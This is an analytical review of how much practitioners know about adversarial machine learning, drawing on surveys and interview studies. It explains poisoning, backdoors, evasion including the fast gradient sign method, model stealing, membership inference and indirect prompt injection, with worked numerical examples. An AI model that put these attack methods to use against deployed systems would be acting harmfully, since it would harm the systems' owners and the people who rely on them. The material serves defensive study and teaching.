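# Practitioner Unawareness of Adversarial Machine Learning and the Exposure of Deployed Systems

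## Adversarial attacks and the meaning of "known unknown"

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. These attacks exploit the learning itself. For example, someone can put stickers on a stop sign so that a car's software takes it for a speed-limit sign, without needing a password. Breaking into a machine-learning system with a stolen password is different, because the same method would work on other computers too, and ordinary security (passwords, encryption, access control) exists to prevent it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction and leaves attacks on the computers that a model runs on to traditional cybersecurity.

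Researchers have studied these attacks for about two decades, but many practitioners (the people who build, deploy, run or secure machine-learning systems at work) know little about them. The size and importance of that gap depend a good deal on the attack and on what counts as knowing about it.

### Where each attack acts

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a developer supplies examples, usually labeled with the right answer (such as an email labeled "spam"), and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's answers come close to the labels. Once deployed, the model receives new inputs and returns an answer for each, often with a confidence score. An attacker can interfere with what goes into training or with the finished model's inputs and outputs.

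In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the resulting model misbehaves. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, describes an early case in which researchers wrote spam full of ordinary words, and a filter trained on those messages began to reject legitimate mail. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that takes effect only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular mark on a road sign. The model performs normally on inputs without the trigger, so the owner's usual tests don't reveal the backdoor. The attacker plants the backdoor during training and presents the trigger after the model is deployed. The attacker may not need access to the victim's own training data. Biggio and Roli describe attackers who corrupt a ready-made model, release it publicly and wait for companies to build products on it.

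In an evasion attack, which happens after deployment, the attacker changes an input so that the trained model gives the wrong output. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. For example, printed spectacle frames have defeated face recognition. Biggio and Roli regard the popular picture of a change too small to see as a misconception about security. A criminal who wants to get malicious software past a detector has no reason to keep the change small. He wants the detector to give the wrong answer with as much confidence as possible, and his only real constraint is that the software must still do its damage.

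Attacks require different amounts of knowledge, so researchers first state a threat model: who might attack, what they want, and what they can see and change. In the worst case, the attacker has the model's weights. In the most restrictive case, he can only send inputs and read the outputs, but even then recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. He can also prepare a transfer attack without querying the target, by training a substitute model on similar data and finding an adversarial example that fools it. He then uses that example on the real system. This often succeeds, apparently because models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between categories.

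Two other attacks extract information from deployed models without making their answers wrong. Model stealing means copying a model without consent. An attacker can send many queries and train an imitation on the replies, or take the model file itself, which is much easier when the model is inside a device that anyone can buy. Membership inference means using a model's outputs to find out whether a given record was in its training data. If the training data came from patients of an HIV clinic, confirming that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

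Prompt injection is specific to language models, and it too acts at the time of use. The attacker places text where the model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The attacker may type the text in directly or, in indirect prompt injection, leave it in a web page or document that the model later retrieves. Most attacks in the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues fall under one or two kinds of harm, but prompt injection appears under loss of service, wrong behaviour and leaked information. Part of the reason is that developers now connect language models to private databases and give them tools to browse the web or run commands, so an attacker who controls the model's instructions also gains some control over those databases and tools.

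Spam filters were the first practical target. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a spammer could get past a filter by changing a few well-chosen words while keeping the message readable. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea of evasion back further, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. Poisoning attacks followed between 2006 and 2008, first on software that detects computer worms and then on spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to compute adversarial examples for image classifiers. One of them, led by Szegedy, was studying what a deep neural network (a model built from many layers of simple functions) had learned about objects, not looking for an attack. The group expected to have to alter the objects visibly before the network's answer changed, but found that almost imperceptible alterations were enough. The result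 made the subject so famous that Biggio and Roli felt they had to correct the belief that it began in 2014. In the 2020s attention has spread to language models, which take up a separate half of the 2025 taxonomy. The taxonomy reports more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

### Evasion worked through on a linear classifier

The spam filters of 2004 were linear classifiers, which are still the easiest models for understanding why evasion works. A linear classifier multiplies each input by its own weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b to get the score w·x + b. The output is "yes" if the score is above zero and "no" if it is below.

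Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most a small amount e. Adding e to an input with a positive weight raises the score by e times that weight. Subtracting e from an input with a negative weight raises the score too, by e times the size of the weight. So the attacker moves every input in the direction of its weight's sign, all the small pushes add up, and the score rises by

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

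which is the most that any change within the limit can achieve. The argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

With 1,000 inputs and a mean absolute weight of 0.1, the absolute weights sum to 100, so an e of 0.01 raises the score by 1.0. A score of -0.6, a fairly clear "no", becomes +0.4. If the inputs are pixel brightnesses on a scale from 0 to 1, then 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. A change of 0.006 per pixel is enough to bring the score to zero, and anything beyond that flips the answer. As a check, a formula in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) for turning a linear score into its exact opposite gives a change of 0.012 per input, which takes -0.6 to +0.6.

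The rise comes mostly from the number of inputs. With ten inputs and the same weights, it would be 0.01, and the answer would not change. The limit on the change to each input stays fixed, but the total rise grows as inputs are added, and images have a great many inputs.

Suppose a conscientious tester who has never heard of adversarial examples checks the same classifier against noise by randomly moving each input up or down by 0.01. Unlike the attacker's changes, hers mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.1, the score typically shifts by about 0.03, and flipping the answer would take a shift about nineteen times larger. She could repeat the test for years without seeing the failure that the attacker produces on the first attempt. Goodfellow and colleagues make the general point that such noise has, on average, no effect on the score. Good results on noisy data are therefore almost no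 evidence that a classifier resists evasion, and a practitioner who relies on them has no way of discovering the problem.

Real classifiers fail like this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% when every pixel was shifted by 0.25 in the worst direction. That is a large shift, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them. A deep network has no single list of weights that gives the worst direction, so the attacker computes how the model's error changes with each pixel and shifts every pixel in the direction that increases the error. This is called the fast gradient sign method, and it made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the digits.

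It is less clear why the attack works so well on deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that these networks behave almost linearly around any given input, so the arithmetic above would carry over. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the original images and their adversarial versions lay in different linear pieces of the network, and that the network was less linear along the attacker's direction than along a random one. The worked example is exact for a linear classifier, but it is probably the wrong explanation for deep networks, even though the attack derived from it works on them.

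### Known to whom?

Donald Rumsfeld, the US Secretary of Defense, made the phrases "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" famous at a press briefing in 2002, and writers on security soon borrowed them. A known unknown is a kind of danger that people understand without knowing where, when or how badly it will affect a given system. For example, a bank knows that fraudsters will send its staff deceptive emails. It does not know when the emails will arrive or who will click on them, but it can train people, set money aside and buy insurance. An unknown unknown is a danger that the person responsible does not know exists, so nobody budgets for it.

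Both phrases leave out whose knowledge they refer to, and in the machine learning literature the answer varies by author.

Biggio and Roli use "known" to mean known to the research field. They recommend that designers think like the attacker before release by listing the threats, simulating them, adding countermeasures where necessary, and repeating the process. They acknowledge that designers can only simulate attacks that somebody has thought of, so modelled attacks rest on known unknowns. They consider unforeseen attacks the real threat in many security problems and compare them to zero-day attacks, which exploit software flaws that the makers have not yet discovered.

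Their survey gives a good example, though for a different purpose. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tested it, competently and in good faith, against every attack they knew. The most aggressive evasion they could conceive got only 0.025% of the malicious files past the detector. They attributed this to its nonlinear design, which they believed an attacker could not invert. Biggio and several co-authors, including Šrndić and Laskov, then wrote an attack aimed at nonlinear models, and the design no longer protected the detector.

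*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) formalizes part of this idea. The developer trains against an assumed set of possible changes, S, while the real attacker has a set T. The attacker is foreseen if T lies within S, and unforeseen if T contains all of S and more. In the unforeseen case, good performance against S may be little evidence of good performance against T. If the linear classifier's developer had assumed changes of at most 0.005 per input, the worst possible rise would have been 0.5, the score would have stopped at -0.1, and the input would have passed as safe. The attacker who can change each input by 0.01 still flips the classification. These definitions leave out an attacker who does something different in kind, such as poisoning the training data of a model hardened against evasion, which seems closer to what people usually mean by an unknown unknown.

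The second use of the phrase comes from an interview in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a Microsoft study of how organisations protect their models. A respondent called traditional software attacks "a known unknown" and attacks on the organisation's own models "unknown unknown". Here, "unknown" means unknown to the person running the system. Researchers had already been publishing for years on most of the attacks that the interviewers had in mind.

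Taken strictly, the remark undermines itself, because a person who can say that there are attacks on their models already knows that the danger exists. The respondent probably meant that they knew there was a danger but could not say what it was, how it would arrive or what to do about it. This is better than complete ignorance but a long way from the bank's position with fraudulent email, so it does not fit well under either "known" or "unknown".

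(A third use turns up in computer science and is easy to confuse with these. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) the terms describe a model's own errors: a known unknown is a mistake made with low confidence, an unknown unknown one that the model's confidence gives no warning of. A classifier whose training pictures showed only black dogs, and cats that were white or brown, will be sure that a white dog is a cat. No attacker is involved.)

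The same attack can be a known unknown to the research field and an unknown unknown to the person running the system. Researchers have known since 2004 at the latest that linear classifiers can be evaded, but an engineer who trained one last month to sort insurance claims may never have come across the idea. Only research can shrink the field's unknown unknowns, and no one can predict when it will. The engineer's problem is easier to fix, at least in principle, because somebody only has to pass on knowledge that already exists. However, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that researchers' results and recommendations often do not reach practitioners, while the security of these systems still depends largely on what practitioners happen to know.

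### Five levels of awareness

"Aware" can mean anything from having seen a headline to having fixed the problem, so it helps to separate five levels of awareness. A person can be at different levels for different attacks.

1. **Never heard of it.** For this person the attack is an unknown unknown in the strict sense.
2. **Heard of it.** The person knows that image classifiers can be fooled, say, but could not explain how. The respondent quoted above was probably about here.
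3. **Working knowledge.** The person understands the attack well enough to assess their own system against it: what an attacker would have to see and change, and what would count as success. For the linear classifier this includes knowing that the sum of the absolute weights sets the possible damage.
4. **Able to assess one's own system.** The person also has the access, the tools and the time. They can open the model, find that the weights sum to 100, and count how many real inputs score within 1.0 of zero. An engineer who rents a model from a cloud provider may have excellent working knowledge and no weights to look at.
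5. **Has put a defence in place.** For example, the person has retrained the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels.

It is only at the fourth level that the danger becomes a known unknown of the useful sort, one whose size somebody can estimate.

Teams can skip levels. A team may have a defence because a supplier switched it on, yet know nothing about the attack it guards against. Another may assess its system carefully, conclude that nobody has a motive to attack it, and reasonably do nothing. Even reaching the top level does not make a system safe. Vassilev and colleagues describe a single research project that circumvented 13 published defences, all developed by specialists.

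Studies of practitioners measure different levels, so a low percentage in one is compatible with a high percentage in another. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), another interview study, had participants rate their familiarity with various attacks, which mainly measures the second level. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked about working knowledge, the third level, and separately about whether organisations secured their models at all, the fifth. Skill at building models is a poor guide to any of these levels. Participants in the 2021 study also took a test of their machine-learning knowledge, and all of them were knowledgeable, yet they knew few of the attacks well.

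## How many practitioners know about adversarial attacks

Most practitioners surveyed had heard of at least one kind of attack on machine learning. Far fewer seem to have working knowledge, the third of the five levels above, though the evidence for this is limited. The main studies appeared between 2020 and 2022, and the researchers variously asked whether people recognised an attack, whether their organisation understood the subject, or whether they had taken a course. More recent surveys mostly cover what businesses do or worry about.

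### Recognising an attack

The most useful figure on recognition comes from Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. Between July and October 2020 they ran an online questionnaire, advertised through their institutions and on LinkedIn, Reddit and other social media. After they removed students, 83 participants remained. Participants read short descriptions of four attacks: poisoning, evasion, inversion (querying a model to learn about its training data) and impersonation (imitating someone's data record, for example to gain access). For each attack, they indicated whether they had put a protection in place, were familiar with the attack but had no protection, or were not familiar with it.

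About 24% of the respondents, or 20 people, said they were unfamiliar with all four attacks. Boenisch and colleagues describe this group as people who had never heard of any of them, which is a little stronger than the answer on the form. Someone who vaguely remembered a headline about adversarial examples could honestly tick "not familiar". Conversely, someone who had never heard of an attack could find its description familiar, for example the idea of slipping false records into the training data. The 24% is therefore a rough estimate of how many people were at the first level for all four attacks.

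More than half of the participants recognised each attack, with no significant difference between the four, yet a quarter of the sample, twenty people, recognised none. If half of the participants were unfamiliar with each attack, and knowing one attack had no bearing on knowing another, only about 6% (0.5⁴), or five people, would be unfamiliar with all four. This suggests that knowledge is concentrated among practitioners who have encountered the subject and recognise several attacks, while others have not encountered it at all.

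The list was also fairly easy. Its four attacks, which did not include model stealing, came from a pilot study in which 41 people at AI-related companies and 32 students described in their own words the threats they knew of. Participants in the main survey were therefore shown attacks that rather similar people had already thought of.

Boenisch and colleagues also gave every participant an awareness score between 0 and 1, and the median was .389. This looks like a mark of 39% in an exam, but it is a purely relative measure. The researchers started with 18 items (the four attacks and 14 protective measures) and applied factor analysis, a statistical method for estimating a common trait behind correlated answers. They dropped five items that correlated too weakly with the trait, one of which was adversarial training, the defence of training a model on adversarial examples. The other 13 items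 produced raw scores from -1.55 to 2.21, which the researchers rescaled so that the lowest scorer got 0 and the highest got 1:

score = (raw score + 1.55) / 3.76

The median score of .389 corresponds to a raw score of about -0.09. Raw factor scores average zero by construction, so the median participant was close to the average participant. If one more person had taken part, an expert with a raw score of 4, the median would have dropped to about .26, even though the other participants knew just as much as before. The score can be used to compare participants with one another, but it can't show that awareness in the sample was low, a conclusion the researchers partly base on it. The 24% figure is better evidence for that conclusion.

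Recognising an attack from a description is easier than thinking of it unaided. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people and asked them, before mentioning any attack, to name the most pressing security challenges in their work with AI. Almost everyone answered. Sorted by theme, the answers included 21 mentions of adversarial machine learning, 35 of ordinary security problems such as access control, and 52 of data issues (leaks, sensitive records, difficulties with sharing). Participants named poisoning seven times, evasion three times and model stealing once.

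These counts suggest that few practitioners bring up adversarial attacks unless somebody else does first. The counts don't measure ignorance, because an engineer can understand evasion and still consider stolen passwords more urgent.

### Working knowledge

The only direct figure comes from the Microsoft study, in which 5 of the 28 organisations interviewed (18%) said they had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention the figure in passing while arguing for a shared catalogue of attacks. The organisations assessed themselves, and the interviewers report no test of what they knew.

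The 18% figure is also a share of organisations, so it doesn't measure how many individual practitioners know about adversarial attacks. At each of the 28 organisations, the interviewers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, although in some places one person did both jobs. With two separate people everywhere, there would have been 56 interviewees. If an organisation could claim working knowledge when only one of the two had it, then between 5 and 10 of the 56 had it, or 9 to 18%. If both had to have it, the number could be anywhere from 10 to 33, or 18 to 59%. The upper end is hard to believe, because exactly one interviewee at each of the other 23 organisations would need to have working knowledge. Still, 18% of organisations is compatible with quite different shares of individuals, and two interviewees can't reveal much about the staff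 of the 18 organisations that had more than 1,000 employees.

Boenisch and colleagues wrote that the 24% of people in their study who recognised no attack aligned with the Microsoft findings. The Microsoft figure is similar in size, but it measures nearly the opposite, the share of organisations that claimed to understand the subject.

In the larger sample of Grosse and colleagues, 82% of the participants said they had taken a lecture or an intense course in machine learning, 34.5% in security and 28.7% in adversarial machine learning. The paper reports these figures as knowledge of each area, but this measure would exclude a person who learned about evasion from research papers and include one who sat through a lecture and forgot it.

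The first of these errors is probably larger. When Boenisch and colleagues asked where people had learned about the security of machine learning, 30% named university courses, 73.5% practice and 67.5% self-study (respondents could give several answers). So 28.7% is a reasonable estimate of how many people in the sample had been taught the subject, and probably an underestimate of how many had learned something about it. It doesn't measure how many had working knowledge. The course-takers presumably fall between the second and third levels, and the other 99 could be at any level.

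None of these studies showed participants a system and asked what an attacker would need to defeat it. That would be the obvious test of working knowledge, and without it the third level relies on participants' descriptions of their own knowledge.

### Having a defence in place

The numbers are lower still at the fifth level. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked 28 organisations whether they secured their machine-learning systems. Three, all government bodies, abstained, and 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer did not secure them. The paper's introduction instead says that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools. Perhaps somebody added the three abstainers to the 22, or confused the number of answers with the number of negative ones. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, since the proportions are 88% and 89%.

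A more serious ambiguity is that the paper equates lacking the right tools with not securing a system, though an organisation might do something about its models and still feel badly equipped. It does seem clear that few planned to spend much on the problem, since only six of the 28, all large or governmental, were ready to assign staff to it.

In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, between 10 and 20% of individuals reported a protection against each attack. (The paper's text describes them as having implemented an attack, perhaps to test a defence, but the questionnaire answer was about preventing one.) This range is consistent with the Microsoft result, allowing for the different samples. It also means that most people who recognised a given attack had done nothing about it, though some may have had good reasons.

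The *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has newer data on practice, from a larger sample. Interviewers telephoned businesses in January and February 2024 and asked for the person responsible for cyber security. They completed 350 interviews, 239 of them with businesses that already used AI. Of those 239, 40% had security practices specifically for AI, 47% had none and 13% were unsure.

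The 47% is not evidence of improvement on the 88% of four years earlier, because the two questions are too different. DSIT also asked businesses that had or planned such practices to describe them. The most common answer was firewalls (27%), followed by keeping personal data from third parties (19%), and 29% could not say what the practices were. Most of these practices are ordinary security, so a business can answer "yes" because it has a firewall, even if nobody who works there has heard of evasion.

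The businesses also differ from the people in the earlier studies. They mostly bought ready-made systems instead of training models, and the most common AI product among them was ChatGPT. Only one result in the survey concerns knowledge. Among businesses that had no AI-specific practices and did not intend to have any, 14% gave as a reason that they had not considered the matter or did not know enough about it. Because this figure counts only stated reasons, it does not show that the other 86% were well informed.

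The trade publication SecurityBrief UK reported that a survey by the IT supplier ANS found that 42% of respondents proactively build security into AI projects. This figure deserves little weight here because ANS sells IT services and the figure also concerns practice rather than knowledge.

### Which attacks worry practitioners

Researchers have asked practitioners more often about their worries than about their knowledge, and people reporting on these studies sometimes confuse the two. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked each organisation which attack on a list would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, six model stealing, four model inversion, four backdoors, three membership inference and two adversarial examples. None chose physical adversarial examples, such as altered road signs.

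These answers add up to 29, although there were 28 organisations and each could choose only one attack. The paper's table of organisation types also adds up to 29, so one organisation may appear twice in both tables. One vote more or less would not change the order of the top answers.

Evasion ranked surprisingly low for the attack that made the field famous. But the result can't show that organisations were ignorant of it, since the interviewers had just gone through the list. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that physical attacks ranked low because the organisations they spoke to had no cars or drones. They also suggest that organisations worried about poisoning because they remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was soon repeating their abuse. One financial company in the study mentioned Tay.

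Participants in the study by Grosse and colleagues also rated poisoning as the attack most relevant to their work. The order of the questions may partly explain this. The researchers could not shuffle the attacks, so poisoning always came first, and they suspected that participants got tired and gave lower ratings later on. The researchers also included an invented, nonsensical threat, in which altered training data deletes a model that has not been trained yet. Participants rated it clearly lower than every real attack, so most of them must have read the descriptions with some care, though a few said they were very concerned about it.

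Teams can worry a lot about an attack they barely understand, and familiarity doesn't seem to explain how they rank the attacks. In the study by Boenisch and colleagues, participants were about equally familiar with poisoning and evasion.

### Who knows more

In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, awareness rose with years of experience in machine learning. The rank correlation was .36, so experience accounts for roughly 13% of the variation in awareness rankings. People who designed their own models or tools also scored higher than those who mainly applied existing software.

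Academic degree made no detectable difference to awareness, but education varied little in the sample. Of the 83 participants, 80 had at least a bachelor's degree and 68 had a master's or a doctorate. Nearly two thirds of the participants called the security of their models important or very important, but this opinion was barely correlated with their awareness scores (.07).

A background in security looks like a better predictor of who knows about adversarial attacks. The percentages that Grosse and colleagues report for combinations of courses imply that 48 participants had taken a course in security, and that about 25 of those (52%) had also taken one in adversarial machine learning. Of the 91 without a security course, only about 15 (16%) had. Some of this gap will arise because people who take one course tend to take others, and a security course may itself have introduced some participants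 to the attacks.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for concern: professionals with a background in security were more concerned about adversarial attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. The researchers recruited their 12 participants at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through their university's alumni board, so the findings are less current than the publication date suggests.

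With so few participants, a single answer can determine whether a result is statistically significant. Nine of the 12 had worked in security and three had not. Suppose, as a simplified example, that eight of the nine were concerned about attacks and none of the other three were. Fisher's exact test, which Kakkad and colleagues used, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if background and concern were unrelated. Here that probability is .018, below the conventional threshold of .05. If one of the three people without security experience had also been concerned, it would be .13, and the result would no longer be significant.

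The researchers also ran six such tests. The p-values were .017 and .035 for security, .101 and .056 for machine learning, and .06 and .001 for privacy. With six tests, one may well fall below .05 by chance, and the usual simple remedy (the Bonferroni correction) is to divide the threshold by six, which gives about .008. Only the privacy result of .001 falls below that threshold; neither security result does. The "significant" .035 for security also differs very little from the "non-significant" .056 for machine learning. Some of the paper's other numbers are hard to trust too. For example, it reports that about 95% of the participants had worked with machine-learning algorithms, but no count out of 12 gives that percentage.

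The link between a security background and concern is plausible, mostly because the course data from Grosse and colleagues support it. The 12 answers add very little evidence, and they measure concern rather than awareness.

### Sampling error and biased recruitment

Small samples leave a wide margin for chance. A 95% interval can be thought of as the set of true shares that are reasonably compatible with the observed one. For an observed share p̂ among n answers, a common method due to Wilson includes every true share p for which

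|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 5 organisations out of 28, p̂ is .179. The condition holds for true shares from about 8% to about 36%, and the observed result would be surprising if the true share were outside that range. The table shows the same calculation for the main figures.

| Source | What the figure counts | Result | 95% interval | Level of awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boenisch and colleagues | People unfamiliar with all four attacks | 20 of 83 (24%) | 16 to 34% | First |
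| Grosse and colleagues | People who had taken a course in adversarial machine learning | 40 of 139 (29%) | 22 to 37% | Between second and third |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Organisations that claimed working knowledge | 5 of 28 (18%) | 8 to 36% | Third |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Organisations that did not secure their models | 22 of 25 (88%) | 70 to 96% | Below fifth |
| DSIT | AI-using businesses without AI-specific security practices | About 112 of 239 (47%) | 41 to 53% | Below fifth, but ordinary security counts as a defence |

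The intervals assume a random sample, and none of the studies had one. The DSIT survey has the narrowest interval, but only 3% of the 10,924 businesses called completed it, and the department warns that the results do not represent British business as a whole. Recruitment probably causes more error than chance in all of these studies.

The studies of what practitioners know seem to be biased mostly towards people who know more than average. Boenisch and colleagues offered no payment and told people that the questionnaire was about machine learning security. Of the 1,471 people who opened the link, 94 finished, and the researchers expected people interested in the subject to be overrepresented.

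Grosse and colleagues recruited first from their own contacts and then wrote to members of Slack groups, including one for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing models against attacks. About a quarter of their participants were academics without industry experience. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had not come across the topic or did not find it relevant. Counting those nine as people who had not taken a course would lower the share who had from 29% to 27%, but there is no way to count the people who never replied. Siva Kumar and colleagues chose organisations with fairly mature machine-learning work, more than three quarters of them in security-sensitive fields, including ten cybersecurity companies.

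Awareness may be higher than these studies suggest. The Microsoft sample contains no startups, some of which may know the subject well. Over half of the participants in the study by Boenisch and colleagues had at most three years of experience, and awareness rises with experience, although a much larger survey of data scientists found a similar share of newcomers. People who had never heard of these attacks in 2020 have also had six years to learn of them.

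If people who recognised at least one attack were twice as likely to finish the questionnaire of Boenisch and colleagues as people who recognised none, the 20 respondents who recognised none would represent 40, against 63 who recognised something, and the true share recognising none would be 39%. If they were three times as likely to finish, it would be 49%. For most practitioners to have heard of no attack, they would therefore have to be more than three times as likely to finish. A bias that strong is possible with a completion rate of 6%, but it is a large assumption.

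The same exercise gives the opposite result for working knowledge. For most organisations to have it, those with working knowledge would have to have been just over a fifth as likely to take part as those without. The known biases would make them more likely to take part.

On this evidence, most practitioners who build models have probably heard of at least one adversarial attack. It is less clear whether most would recognise any single attack, since just over half of one self-selected sample did, and a modest bias would turn that majority into a minority. Most practitioners probably lacked working knowledge in 2020, when even the upper end of the interval for organisations was well below half. That may well still be true, though none of these studies has measured it again. The 2020 figure is uncertain more because it relies on what 28 organisations said about themselves than because the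 sample was small.

### Prompt injection and the newer surveys

Siva Kumar, Boenisch, Grosse and their respective colleagues did not ask about prompt injection, which now affects a large share of new systems. The attack is well publicised, and according to *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026), the security organisation OWASP put it first in its 2025 list of the top ten risks to applications built on language models. That ranking is security specialists' judgement of the attack's importance, and it does not show how many developers have read the list or could tell whether their own application is exposed.

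The more recent *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews about language models with staff of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Participants first named challenges of their own. The interviewers then showed them definitions of five risks specific to language models, because security experts might not have had these in mind. This order is a good way to separate what people think of unaided from what they recognise when someone describes it. However, one of the five risks was model drift, a gradual loss of performance that needs no attacker, so the interviews cover more than awareness of attacks.

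The British government has also surveyed companies that sell security services and tools for AI or for software development. According to *New DSIT survey on AI and software cyber security*, the questionnaire closed in January 2026. The answers should help to map what a business can buy, but they won't show whether the people building AI systems know what they need protection from.

Filling the gap with the older percentages would be unwise. A software developer can now connect a language model to a company's customer database without training a model, taking a machine learning course or joining any of the online groups where the earlier researchers found their participants. That developer may well have heard of prompt injection but never of data poisoning. A data scientist in 2020 could have heard of poisoning, but hardly anyone was discussing prompt injection then.

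## Why practitioners leave their models undefended

Most practitioners have heard of at least one attack on machine learning, yet in every survey that asked, fewer than half had a defence in place. Before defending against an attack they know about, someone has to believe it could hit their own system, find out whether it would work there, and have the time and authority to act. Two interview studies describe in some detail which of these steps stop practitioners.

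Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (an earlier version appeared in 2021 as *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*), interviewed 15 people at European start-ups. Participants described a project, drew its steps from data collection to finished product on a digital whiteboard, and discussed where attacks might occur. The interviewers then showed them short descriptions of evasion, poisoning and membership inference and asked whether each attack mattered to the project. In a questionnaire afterwards, most participants said they had heard of the common attacks, but only one claimed to know any of them well enough to write down the mathematics. The interviews therefore mainly show how people think about attacks they have heard of but don't know well. According to the paper, the interviews took place in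 2019 but had to be held online because of Covid-19, so the true date is probably 2020 or later.

### Attacks imagined as break-ins

Asked about evasion, a participant at a healthcare company said that an attacker would have to know how the company deployed its model and "which keys we use". Keys control who can get into a server. An evasion attacker doesn't need them if he can get his input to the model in the ordinary way. A colleague at the same company thought that membership inference would require logging in to the company's computers, when all the attacker has to do is send records to the model and study its answers. A participant at another company heard the word "backdoor" and thought of a Python package with something malicious hidden in it. That is a real danger, but inspecting packages won't reveal poisoned training examples. (Bieringer and colleagues partly blame the wording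 of their own questionnaire for this one.)

Attacks on models often use the access that a company gives its users, but in all three cases the participant pictured an intruder getting past a barrier.

Ordinary security still helps. If only verified customers can query a model, an attacker needs an account, and a limit on queries slows model stealing. But accounts are easy to get when the product is for sale, and an attacker can prepare a transfer attack without querying the target.

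The participants didn't simply treat the two subjects as one. Bieringer and colleagues labelled the topics in each transcript and checked which ones came up together. Model stealing and code theft came up together six times. Three participants talked about membership inference and eleven about data breaches, but the two topics came up together only twice. Evidently, someone can worry about leaked records without considering that a model's answers might leak them.

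Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) found the same misunderstanding in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, a study based on interviews with 21 people who built machine-learning models or prepared data for them. One engineer believed that adversarial examples could only come from somebody deep inside the company's systems, even though outsiders could query its models through an interface. A banking manager, whose clients could query models trained on sensitive financial data, relied on the security team to stop any attack before it reached the models. But a dishonest client could extract some of that data through queries the bank allows.

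Several participants formed these misunderstandings during the interview, just after the interviewers had explained the attacks, and it took a detailed discussion to clear them up. Someone who has just heard of an attack may misunderstand it while feeling more confident about it than before.

### Poisoning without a break-in

The clearest case in the start-up interviews is a retail participant who expected that a poisoner would have to "get through the Google cloud infrastructure". Bieringer and colleagues point out that the attack would come through data that users upload.

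Suppose, as a simplified example, that a retailer's system learns the usual price of a product from sellers' listings and flags any listing that strays too far from it. A thousand honest listings average €50. The attacker opens ordinary seller accounts and adds 50 listings at €200. If false records make up a share f of the data, m is the honest average and a is the attacker's price, the learned average rises by

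f × (a − m) = (50 / 1,050) × (200 − 50) ≈ 7.1

so the system now takes €57 for the usual price. The attacker can push it further with more listings or higher prices. He hasn't stolen a password, and Google's servers have worked exactly as they should. Any encryption protects the false listings just as well as the real ones.

The useful checks are on the training data. If the retailer rejected listings above €100 before training, 50 false listings could raise the average by only €2.4. A limit on listings per seller would make the attacker open more accounts. A neural network learns something more complicated than an average, but it also depends on the records it is trained on. A developer who thinks that poisoning requires a break-in has no reason to add data checks, and may well spend the money on access control and consider the problem solved.

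A participant at a business intelligence company understood this better. They said their team would have to check the data by hand because the team did not "blindly trust feedback from the user". Another participant, who reported no education in security or attacks on models, correctly explained how somebody could copy a model by sending it 100,000 images and training on the results.

The retail participant, by contrast, was the only one who reported completing a course on adversarial machine learning. This is one person's answer, and it may be a mistake, since the same participant reported no education in machine learning itself. Bieringer and colleagues found no strong relation in their sample between what people said they had studied and how well they understood the attacks.

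### Doubts about attackers and faith in existing defences

Seven of the 15 start-up participants doubted that anyone had the motive or the ability to attack their models. Four placed the responsibility elsewhere, and nine believed that they already used techniques that worked as defences. These numbers add up to 20, so at least three participants held more than one of these beliefs. Any one belief is enough to justify doing nothing, so correcting it may change little if the person holds another.

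The doubts were mostly about attackers' motives. A participant in human resources software struggled to imagine what an attacker would gain, and one in healthcare wondered who would benefit from fooling a medical model. Whether such doubts are reasonable depends on how common attacks are, but some participants had weak reasons for them. One company let users upload images, and its developer wasn't concerned about poisoning because the company had not seen much of it. But a company that isn't looking for poisoning could easily miss it, especially a backdoor.

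The same developer assumed that somebody might intercept a server password. Participants generally accepted that ordinary threats like this were real, so their doubts about attacks on models don't seem to come from carelessness about security. Those who passed the responsibility to others pointed, for example, to a client whose systems might be compromised or to other teams in the company.

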